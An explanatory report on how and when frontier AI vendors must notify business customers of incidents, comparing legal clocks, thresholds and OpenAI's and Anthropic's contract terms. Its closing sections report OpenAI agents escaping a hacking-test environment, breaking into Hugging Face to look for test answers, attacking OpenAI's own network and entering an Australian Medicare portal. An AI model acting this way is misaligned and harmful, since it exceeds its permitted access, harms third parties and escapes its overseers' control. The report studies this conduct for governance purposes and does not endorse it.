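# When Frontier AI Vendors Must Tell Business Customers About Incidents: Deadlines and Thresholds

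## Who reports to whom, and when the clock starts

Businesses that build on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models on sale, rely heavily on vendors to tell them when something goes wrong, because the models run on computers that those businesses cannot inspect. Contracts and laws both govern these incident notices, but they differ on which events count, who must be told, and how soon.

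Suppose a hospital buys software for drafting clinical notes. The software runs on a language model that its supplier rents from an AI company through a cloud platform. One morning the AI company finds an intruder on the servers that store its customers' requests. Some of those requests contain patient notes, and the same servers hold secret keys that customers' software uses to log in.

The AI company is the vendor, which laws usually call the "provider" or "developer". The software supplier is the deploying customer, a business that uses the vendor's model in its own product or operations. The hospital is a step further down the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes such chains as running from a developer through one or more deployers to a recipient who had no part in producing the result, and concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of the system.

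News of the intrusion can travel in four directions:

- to customers, here the supplier, perhaps by way of the cloud platform;
- to affected third parties, meaning organisations that the incident harmed or exposed but that have no contract with the vendor, such as a laboratory whose server the intruder entered with a stolen key;
- to government, for instance a regulator or an emergency office;
- to the public.

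This report covers notice to customers. The hospital is neither clearly a customer nor clearly a third party, because it has no contract with the vendor but is linked to it by a chain of contracts. Most of the attention in AI law goes to reports to government. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as setting deadlines for reports to authorities, but those reports do not by themselves warn customers.

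The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separates three activities. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government authority after a qualifying event. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it. Under these definitions, a vendor's warning to the hospital's supplier is not incident reporting. It fits best under incident response, where the Forum's comparison table lists "affected parties" among the actors. But the Forum attaches a defined time window only to reporting, so customer notice has none under this scheme.

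### What customers do with a notice

A customer that hears of the intrusion can take steps that the vendor cannot. Many customers run agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act in steps by running programs, reading files or sending messages. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the vendor sees only the calls to its model, not the agent's tools, working environment or outside actions. The customer therefore has to carry out most of the emergency checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents: revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queue of pending work, and preserving logs, conversation history and memory for investigators.

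*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes attackers who break into software vendors, steal keys and access tokens, and use them to enter the systems of the vendors' customers.

Some notices give customers a deadline to act. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* told Mac users to update the company's apps by 12 June 2026 or the apps would stop working. Other notices tell customers which steps are unnecessary. In November 2025, an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) warned of phishing but said customers did not need to replace passwords or keys.

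The customer also has its own legal deadlines. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the hospital is a "controller" and a supplier that handles patient data for it is a "processor". In the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), the EU's data protection regulators take the view that a controller in principle becomes aware of a breach once its processor reports it. They add that the processor should report the breach without first assessing the risk to individuals, because that assessment is the controller's responsibility. A US hospital may be worse off. According to LabCE's *HIPAA Breach Notification Rule, continued*, a training course for health workers, if the contractor acts as the hospital's agent, the hospital's time to report depends on when the contractor discovered the breach. The deadline can therefore pass before the contractor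 tells the hospital about the breach.

### The events

Eight kinds of event come up repeatedly in contracts, laws and company disclosures.

| Event | Meaning | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | A security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of data, or to unauthorised access or disclosure | The intruder copies patient notes |
| Theft of model weights | Someone copies the trained numbers that make up the model and can run it without the vendor's controls | The intruder takes the model and no patient data |
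| Safeguard failure | A filter or monitor stops working, or someone finds a way round it | An update switches off the filter for dangerous drug advice |
| Misuse through a customer's account | Someone uses the customer's access for a purpose that the vendor's rules or the law forbid | A thief writes malware with the supplier's key |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | An agent goes beyond what its operator permitted | The note-drafting agent opens records from another ward |
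| Outage | The service stops or becomes unusable | Doctors cannot retrieve notes for six hours |
| Unsuccessful attempt | A defence blocks a deliberate attack or attempted misuse, or the attack misses its aim | Someone tries thousands of stolen passwords and none works |
| Near miss | A failure or unsafe event could have caused harm but did not | Notes go to the wrong clinic, which deletes them unread |

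An outage can also be a data breach, since the GDPR may treat a loss of access to personal data as one. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that cannot reach critical patient data and has to cancel operations. A media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours is much less likely to have to report the outage.

"Attack" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows an international standard that defines an attack as an attempt, so a contract that promises notice of "attacks" could, read literally, require notice of every failed login. The paper also observes that conventional security reporting assumes an outside attacker and a victim who operates the system. But in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer's own agents were in the attacker's position, because they went beyond their intended limits and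 gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

An unsuccessful attempt is intentional, while a near miss may be accidental. Whether either counts as an "incident" depends on the definition. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public repository, includes near harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has happened.

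### Five ways to start a 72-hour clock

To know when a report is due, a firm needs to know when the clock starts. The fullest treatment of this question is from finance, in the Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, sorted their rules by what starts the clock. Under some rules it starts when the incident occurs, under others when it is detected, and under others when the firm judges that the incident has crossed a threshold of seriousness.

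Data protection law offers another starting point, awareness, which the EDPB takes to mean a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. An organisation may investigate briefly after a first alarm without counting as aware, provided it starts investigating at once. US health law is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification by a business associate* (2012), a contractor counts as having discovered a breach on the first day it knew of the breach or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence", which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

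Suppose the vendor in the hospital example has promised notice within 72 hours, and suppose everything happens at nine in the morning.

| Clock start | What happens | Date | 72 hours end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The intruder gets in | 2 March | 5 March |
| Constructive knowledge | Logs record a strange download that a careful reviewer would have noticed | 9 March | 12 March |
| Detection | An alarm goes off and staff see it | 16 March | 19 March |
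| Awareness | Investigators are reasonably certain that the intruder copied customer data | 17 March | 20 March |
| Determination | Managers formally classify the incident as reportable | 21 March | 24 March |

The choice of clock moves the deadline by nineteen days, even though the time limit in the contract stays the same. With an occurrence clock, the deadline passes eleven days before the vendor knows anything. That seems unfair, though the Financial Stability Board notes that such a clock may encourage firms to invest in better detection. Very few of the authorities it surveyed use one. A detection clock is simple, but the first report may contain little information. A determination clock gives the vendor time to learn what happened and suits incidents that worsen slowly. It also lets the vendor decide when the clock starts, and a customer cannot easily tell whether a long assessment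 is careful or just slow.

The wording of a reporting requirement also affects when firms report. According to the Board's analysis, firms told to report "immediately" may delay while they study the incident, and firms given a fixed deadline tend to report close to it.

### Detection lag and notification lag

Two delays separate the intrusion from the notice to the supplier. Detection lag is the time from an event to its discovery by the party that must report it, and notification lag is the time from that discovery to the notice. In the example, the detection lag is fourteen days. If the vendor waits for its formal determination and then uses all 72 hours, the notification lag is eight days.

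A contractual deadline that runs from detection can shorten only the notification lag, and the delay before detection is often longer. Kutscher reports that the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies, the median was 122 days. Mandiant links the rise to attackers who hide in network equipment that ordinary monitoring does not cover. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and learned of the intrusion from outsiders in the rest. These figures describe intrusions in general, and the detection lag for a misbehaving agent or a failed safeguard could be different.

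A long detection lag can also mean that the logs needed to investigate an incident are gone by the time the notice arrives. A supplier that deletes its logs after 90 days, which Kutscher calls standard and too short, has none left to check if the vendor warns of an intrusion four months old. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may run out before anyone recognises an attack planted gradually.

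The delays add up along the chain. If the vendor tells the cloud platform on 24 March, and the platform and the supplier each take 72 hours to pass the message on, the hospital hears on 30 March. If the hospital then has 72 hours to notify a regulator, its report is due on 2 April, a month after the intruder got in, without anyone having missed a deadline.

### How serious is serious enough

A threshold settles whether a duty applies at all. It can rest on harm, on likelihood or on the kind of event.

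Harm thresholds are the easiest to write down. EU rules for financial firms, for example, use figures such as 100,000 affected clients. But they suit AI vendors poorly, because vendors usually cannot see the harm. A rule that requires confirmed harm will miss incidents in which a developer would see the triggering event, such as stolen weights, but none of the damage that followed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identified such cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which ran ten real and structured AI incidents through a set of criteria for international escalation.

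Some financial authorities ask firms to report incidents that are "likely to" meet the reporting threshold. This leads to earlier reports, but firms must predict how an incident will develop. The GDPR also uses a likelihood threshold, requiring the controller to tell the regulator about a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.

The remaining approach is a list of events that always require notice. Gomez and colleagues borrow it from the World Health Organization, whose member states must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Their list includes theft of weights, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of the developer's control over a model. They designed it for governments. A list for customers would surely include a stolen login key, while stolen weights might matter less to a hospital than to a national security agency.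 A list would still suit customers because the vendor knows what happened on its servers and could give notice on that basis. If it had to estimate the harm first, it would be guessing what the data was for, which the hospital already knows.

An odd request that means little on one account may be part of a campaign if it appears on four hundred. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and assessing them together. Only the vendor can do this across customers, since each customer sees only its own account.

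### Staged notice

Earlier notice tends to be less accurate. The Frontier Model Forum objects to timelines that assume a full root-cause analysis, because they produce premature and unreliable reports. The usual solution is to report in stages, with a short first message, then updates, then a final report. In the Financial Stability Board's version, the first message gives the time of detection, possible causes, the services affected, the steps taken so far and a person to contact. The root cause can wait for the final report. US health law similarly lets a contractor send further details "promptly thereafter as information becomes available", according to the text at FindLaw's *Notification by a business associate*.

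Early reporting works only if a false alarm has few consequences for the vendor. The EDPB states that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, such as a lost USB key later found misfiled in the office. The Financial Stability Board likewise expects firms to "downgrade" a report when an incident proves less serious than first reported.

Disclosure in the Mixpanel case came slowly and in stages. Mixpanel learned of the attacker on 9 November 2025 and told OpenAI that it was investigating. It handed over the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice on 26 November, one day after the handover but seventeen days after Mixpanel's discovery. On 19 December, OpenAI corrected its description of who was affected, adding some ChatGPT users whom it had already notified directly.

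Repeated notices also take up responders' time. In a case study that the Financial Stability Board prepared with a large international bank, a single incident required between 7 and 13 written reports to authorities in the first 72 hours, plus calls to at least five authorities. The small team trying to stop the attack had to check each report. A vendor may have thousands of business customers, and under the EDPB's guidelines a processor whose incident affects several controllers has to report the details to each one.

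## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts promise business customers

A business that buys access to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic accepts several standard documents. The most important one for incident notices is the data processing addendum, which governs how the vendor handles the customer's personal data. The GDPR requires such a contract whenever one company processes personal data for another, and the notice clauses in both vendors' addenda follow that law closely. The clauses deal with leaks of personal data and do little to cover most other events a customer would want to hear about.

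### Forty-eight hours, or no number

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which took effect on 24 February 2025, requires the company to notify the customer in writing "without undue delay, but in any event within 48 hours" of becoming aware of a security breach. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires OpenAI to notify the customer "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach, but sets no 48-hour limit. Both companies still had these versions on their websites in August 2026.

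Anthropic could break its promise even within the 48-hour limit, for instance by holding back news of an obvious breach until hour 47. An OpenAI customer can also complain of undue delay, but OpenAI has no fixed deadline. The customer would have to show how fast a reasonable vendor would have moved, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence for that. However, the Financial Stability Board found that firms tend to report close to a fixed deadline, so Anthropic's customers may often wait most of the two days.

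Neither addendum defines "aware". If a court read the word as EU data protection regulators do, the vendor could investigate briefly before the notice period began, so a customer promised notice within 48 hours may get it three or four days after the first alert.

Anthropic also commits to telling the customer, where reasonably possible, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records involved, the likely consequences, and the measures it has taken or plans to take. The GDPR requires a controller to give its regulator nearly the same information. OpenAI promises "reasonable assistance" with the customer's legal duties, which should produce the same facts, but the customer may have to ask for them. Under Anthropic's clause, a notice is not an admission of fault. This protects Anthropic and probably helps customers too, because a company has a reason to delay a notice if it fears the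 notice will appear as evidence in a lawsuit.

OpenAI asks for more from its own suppliers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires them to give written notice within 48 hours of becoming aware of an "actual or suspected" security incident. The duty covers all information a supplier receives from OpenAI or collects on its behalf, whether or not it is personal data. A separate clause requires suppliers to promptly report any disruption, vulnerability or emerging threat that could compromise their service or OpenAI's data.

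| | Anthropic to its customers | OpenAI to its customers | Suppliers to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest time for notice | 48 hours | No fixed time | 48 hours |
| Clock start | Awareness of a breach | Awareness of a breach | Awareness of an actual or suspected incident |
| Data covered | Personal data that the customer submits | Personal data that OpenAI processes for the customer | All information received from OpenAI or collected for it |
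| Whose security | Anthropic's | OpenAI's, its sub-processors' and that of others acting for it | The supplier's and its subprocessors' |
| Notice in writing | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Vulnerabilities and emerging threats | Not covered | Not covered | Prompt notice |

Some of this difference is reasonable. A supplier reports its suspicions to one security team at OpenAI, whereas OpenAI would have to report its own to a very large number of businesses, many without anyone qualified to judge them. OpenAI also needs early notice from suppliers to meet its own legal deadlines, and it requires them to provide the details it would need to do so. But a customer that deploys OpenAI's models depends on OpenAI in the same way, because it has its own customers and regulators to inform. The supplier terms at least show that OpenAI considers it workable to require a technology company to report even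 suspected incidents within 48 hours.

The supplier terms also require suppliers to reimburse OpenAI if their breach of the security terms causes an incident. The reimbursement covers costs such as legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring, up to the contract's liability limits. OpenAI's addendum for its own customers has no such clause.

### What counts as a breach

Both companies took their definition of a breach almost word for word from the GDPR, but in several cases their small changes determine whether an incident counts as a breach.

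Anthropic's definition covers "a breach of Anthropic's security". Read literally, that excludes a case where an intruder copies prompts from a subprocessor, a company that Anthropic hires to handle customers' personal data, because it was the subprocessor's security that failed. A customer would still have an argument, because Anthropic must hold its subprocessors to data protection obligations substantially as protective as its own and remains liable for what they do. OpenAI avoids the problem by including in its definition data that its sub-processors, or any other third parties acting for it, store or process.

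The kind of data matters more. Anthropic's addendum calls everything a customer submits "Customer Data" and the personal part of it "Customer Personal Data". Anthropic promises to protect all of it but to give notice only about breaches of the personal part. OpenAI's addendum has the same effect because it defines "Customer Data" as personal data. If an intruder copied a customer's source code, a draft merger agreement or login keys pasted into a prompt, neither addendum would require a notice unless the material also contained personal data. It often would, since a name or an email address is enough. But the supplier in the hospital example most urgently needs to replace its secret keys, and those keys might not trigger the clause on their own.

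The standard forms do not describe routine processing of health data. In its description of the processing it covers, Anthropic's addendum lists "None" under "special categories", the GDPR's term for sensitive data such as health records. OpenAI's equivalent entry is that no sensitive data is intended, unless a user unexpectedly includes some. Patient notes are still personal data, so a leak would trigger the notice clauses in both contracts, but a supplier that sends such notes every day would be wise to negotiate its own terms.

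Neither definition sets a minimum level of harm or risk, so a vendor must report even a minor exposure of personal data and let the customer judge how much it matters. The table applies both addenda to the eight events from the previous section.

| Event | Notice due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | Yes, for personal data | Theft of purely commercial information does not count |
| Theft of model weights | No | The weights are not data that the customer submitted |
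| Safeguard failure | No | A broken filter changes what the model will answer and exposes no customer data |
| Misuse through a customer's account | Usually not | The thief may never touch stored personal data |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | Sometimes | It counts if the agent gets past the vendor's security and reaches the customer's personal data |
| Outage | Possibly | EU regulators can treat loss of access to personal data as a breach, but most outages involve no breach of security |
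| Unsuccessful attempt | No | The breach must lead to loss, alteration, disclosure or access |
| Near miss | Yes, if personal data reached the wrong person | There is no harm threshold |

Misuse through a stolen key is the hardest of these to classify. If a thief takes the supplier's key from an employee's laptop and uses it to read files stored with the vendor, the failure was in the supplier's security, so Anthropic's wording seems not to apply. OpenAI's definition refers to "a breach of security" without specifying whose, so the same theft might count. If the thief only uses the key to write malware, no personal data is involved and neither clause applies, even though the supplier is paying for the requests and may face questions from the police.

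An attack on OpenAI in March 2026 shows how the clauses apply when attackers get in but probably fail. Attackers had planted malicious code in Axios, a widely used software library, and an automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran it. The process had access to the certificate that proves to customers that an app comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the attackers had probably not copied the certificate. Even if they had, the theft alone would not have been a personal data breach, so the addendum would not have required OpenAI to notify customers. OpenAI published an account anyway. If the same thing had happened at one of OpenAI's suppliers, the clause on vulnerabilities and emerging threats would probably have required the supplier to tell OpenAI.

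### Other standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the addendum part of the contract but add no general duty for Anthropic to report incidents. The customer, however, must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes that someone has compromised its account, or that a denial-of-service attack on the account may harm the service. The customer is also responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic has no matching duty to warn a customer whose account looks compromised, although it may well see the signs first.

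A customer might learn of an incident when Anthropic suspends its access. Anthropic may do this if it reasonably believes that the service is under attack or at risk, or that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, and it will then use "reasonable efforts" to give written notice. If a thief used a customer's key to write malware, for example, a suspension would at least alert the customer that something was wrong. But the clause does not apply if Anthropic blocks the thief's requests one by one and leaves the account open.

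The confidentiality clause covers everything the customer submits, personal or not, but it contains no express duty to report a theft. Anthropic must protect this material with reasonable care, and must normally tell the customer if a court orders it to hand any over. A customer whose source code leaked could therefore have a claim for carelessness, even though Anthropic had no express duty to disclose the leak. The claim would be small, because the terms exclude damages for lost profits and lost data and cap most liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A claim over late notice would fall under the same cap, so the contract gives a large vendor only a modest financial incentive to notify a small customer promptly.

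OpenAI's *Services Agreement Security Measures* (2024) describe an internal response plan for events that compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of its services or of customer data, which would include a serious outage. In the same passage, OpenAI promises to notify customers only of personal data breaches it becomes aware of, as the addendum provides. OpenAI therefore already has a process for handling the wider set of events, and notifying customers of some of them would mean adding a step to that process.

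These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. A business that rents a model through a cloud platform needs to check the platform's contract instead, because Anthropic's terms apply to Anthropic's own access keys and to offerings that refer to those terms.

### From the vendor to the regulator

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach. The controller must then notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. A controller that takes longer must give reasons. The controller may supply the details in stages.

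Article 33 sets no fixed deadline for processors to report a breach, so OpenAI's clause gives customers roughly what the law already gives them. Anthropic's clause adds a time limit.

EU regulators normally count the controller as aware only once its processor tells it, so the two periods run one after the other. Suppose a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, directly and is the controller of the data it submits. If Anthropic takes its full 48 hours to notify the company, and the company takes its full 72 hours to notify the regulator, the regulator finds out five days after Anthropic became aware. If the law treated the controller as aware as soon as its processor was, as US health law sometimes does, the company would have only 24 hours left when Anthropic's notice arrived.

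Each additional supplier in the chain adds another notice period. If each of *n* suppliers takes 48 hours to pass the news on, the notice to the regulator is due at hour 48*n* + 72.

| Suppliers that each take 48 hours | Notice to regulator due, with 72 hours for the controller | With 96 hours for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hour 120 (5 days) | Hour 144 (6 days) |
| 2 | Hour 168 (7 days) | Hour 192 (8 days) |
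| 3 | Hour 216 (9 days) | Hour 240 (10 days) |
| 4 | Hour 264 (11 days) | Hour 288 (12 days) |

The hospital is in the third row, behind an AI company, a cloud platform and a software supplier. Nine days is the outer limit only if all three have promised notice within 48 hours. If any of them has promised only to avoid undue delay, nobody can calculate an outer limit. A hospital that wants its regulator notified within a week of the AI company discovering an incident has 96 hours to divide among the three suppliers, or 32 hours each. Its contract is with the software supplier, so it can get these shorter deadlines only if that supplier secures a matching promise from the cloud platform, and the platform secures one from the AI company.

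Suppliers can reduce delays along the chain without changing any deadline by forwarding a first alert as soon as it arrives, before they have worked out how it affects them. The 48 hours is most useful to a company that has to investigate its own systems, and an intermediary that only forwards a message should rarely need that long.

### The proposal for 96 hours

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of a pending change to EU law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. According to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*, it would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach and would require a report only when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to individuals, which is a much higher threshold than the current one.

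National governments set out their position in the Council of the EU's press release of 21 October 2026, *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council supports both the 96-hour deadline and the higher threshold. The Council would replace the single EU-wide reporting point that the Commission wanted with one entry point in each member state.

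None of this is law yet. Talks on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from another law firm, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The timetable has also slipped. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, records that EU leaders called in March for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026. By November, Lewis Silkin gave the leaders' target as the end of 2027. A business signing a contract now should assume 72 hours.

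If the change passes, the controller at the end of the chain will get the extra day. That would help a hospital that receives a vague notice and needs time to work out which patients are involved, but the notice would not arrive any sooner. The higher threshold could matter more. Regulators would receive fewer reports, but vendors would still have to notify their customers of every personal data breach, because the addenda contain no risk test. Each customer would then have to decide whether the risk was high, largely from what the vendor had told it, so the details that Anthropic promises "where reasonably possible" would become more valuable.

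### The clauses and the Mixpanel breach

The November 2025 breach at Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, is a useful test because it also involved OpenAI's business customers. OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse activity on the website where developers manage their access to its models. The data the attacker exported could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user and organisation ID numbers. OpenAI reported that the attacker obtained no prompts, passwords or access keys.

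Mixpanel reports in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected a "smishing" campaign (phishing by text message) on 8 November. OpenAI's date for the discovery, 9 November, could also be right, since Mixpanel may have noticed the messages a day before it found out what they had led to.

OpenAI states that Mixpanel told it about the investigation but doesn't say when, which is the most important date. Mixpanel writes that it "proactively communicated" with affected customers, also without giving a date. OpenAI was still contacting customers when it published its notice on 26 November, the day after it received the data. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* dates Mixpanel's public statement to a Thursday, which would be 27 November.

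If OpenAI's supplier terms of June 2025 applied to Mixpanel, they covered the data, because Mixpanel collected it on OpenAI's behalf. Written notice would have been due by 11 November, counting from OpenAI's date, or by 10 November if the phishing campaign alone made Mixpanel suspect an incident. Mixpanel may have met that deadline. The terms require details only "where possible" and set no deadline for a full account, so a supplier could send a short warning on time and then take another two weeks to provide the data, as seems to have happened here.

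OpenAI's duty to its customers is less clear. Its current addendum took effect only in January 2026, but the wording can still be applied to the Mixpanel breach. Mixpanel would count as a third party acting on OpenAI's behalf, so the location of the breach would not matter. However, the addendum covers personal data that OpenAI processes on the customer's behalf to provide the service, and OpenAI used Mixpanel to understand how people used its product and to improve it. That looks like OpenAI's own purpose, which would make OpenAI the controller of this data and put the breach outside the addendum. A customer could reply that the names and addresses belonged to its employees, who are among the people the addendum lists, and that they had to give these details to use the service. OpenAI probably has the better argument. If so, the contract gave business customers no right to notice of a breach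 that exposed their staff to phishing, and OpenAI notified them because of its duties as a controller, because of other laws or by choice.

Anthropic's wording would make a customer's case even harder. OpenAI stressed that the incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". If one of Anthropic's suppliers were breached and Anthropic could truthfully say the same about its own systems, it could argue that there had been no breach of "Anthropic's security" and that the 48-hour period had never started.

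If the clauses did apply, however, allowing 48 hours for Mixpanel, 48 for OpenAI and 72 for the customer, a regulator would have heard about the incident by 16 November. OpenAI actually gave notice on 26 November, so a customer's 72 hours would have ended on 29 November, thirteen days after the earlier date. OpenAI might still have met its own deadline if it became reasonably certain that personal data was involved only when it received the dataset on 25 November, about a day before it gave notice. But if Mixpanel's first message had already made that clear, OpenAI may have waited up to two weeks.

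A duty to report suspected incidents would have avoided that dispute. Customers would have received a brief, possibly mistaken warning in mid-November and could have told staff then to distrust emails that appeared to come from OpenAI. Some customers would have been warned about an incident that turned out not to affect them. That seems acceptable for a risk like phishing, where the precaution is easy to take and the danger begins as soon as the attacker has the addresses.

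## The Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's later disclosures

In the incidents that OpenAI disclosed from July 2026 onwards, its own AI agents got into other organisations' systems during training and testing, unlike the Mixpanel case, in which an outsider broke into one of OpenAI's suppliers. Most of the victims were third parties that either weren't buying OpenAI's models or were buying them for purposes unconnected with the incident, so no customer contract entitled them to a warning. The cases still matter to customers because their unusually exact dates show how long a frontier vendor took to notice what its models had done and then to tell anyone.

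### How OpenAI found out

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, puts the start of the attack on 9 July, probably because those dates include the agents' preparations.

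Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", so presumably between 13 and 15 July. The intruder had spread through several internal systems over the weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been limited.

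The company disclosed the intrusion before it had finished investigating. It said the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and it was still checking whether customer data was involved. It promised to contact affected parties directly and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which AI model was behind it.

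OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day, 17 July, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. The agents had started attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to the technical report, these attacks set off the alert, though they had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was therefore lucky to find out when it did. If the agents had not attacked its network, it might have learned of its role in the break-in only when Hugging Face traced the attack back.

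On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own incident, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, which connected the two cases. OpenAI had incomplete evidence when it sent the warning, and the reply supplied much of what was missing. A vendor that waits until it is certain before contacting anyone may be waiting for facts that only the other party has.

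OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It named two kinds of model: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a more capable one that it later described as a research prototype never intended for release. On 28 July, it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

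### The warnings before July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same kind of behaviour in a hacking test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident and made repairs. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

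The managers responsible for the July response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

Contracts that start the notification deadline when the vendor "becomes aware" of an incident leave open whose awareness counts. In this case, a research team knew something in late May, on-call staff knew more in June, and senior managers did not put it together until late July. None of them could have known about the break-in before it happened, but if the AI agents had already been inside a customer's systems in May, the deadline could have shifted by weeks depending on whose awareness counted. US health law counts what any employee or agent of the contractor knows, except the person who committed the breach. OpenAI's and Anthropic's addenda leave the question to a court.

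### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face case led OpenAI to search its records for other incidents. In one of those it found, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

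*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the timeline using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia four weeks later, at 2:42 am on 10 September.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed it until a daily check at 2:12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it was sent. The agency's security staff began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on the 15th. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

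The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed them. But OpenAI's later public statement, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left its passwords and keys unchanged. The mistake would be forgivable in a quick first notice, but OpenAI had four weeks to check before sending this one.

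The Australian government made the breach public on a Thursday, apparently 24 September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, while the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. OpenAI may have been too slow even if the impact was minor. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

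A deploying customer can use its contract to name the address for incident notices and the people who must monitor it. Services Australia had no such arrangement with OpenAI, which used a public inbox to notify the agency. But a customer may be no better off than the agency if its notices go to the employee who opened the account three years ago.

### More than 100 organisations

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company sends a notice when a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. In doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear whether data was meant to be public, OpenAI errs on the side of sending one. It stresses that a notice does not mean a model accessed private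 information or compromised a system.

These criteria are broader than the definition of a breach in OpenAI's data processing addendum, which requires harm to personal data. OpenAI can therefore notify an organisation it has never dealt with about an event that it would have no contractual duty to report to a paying customer.

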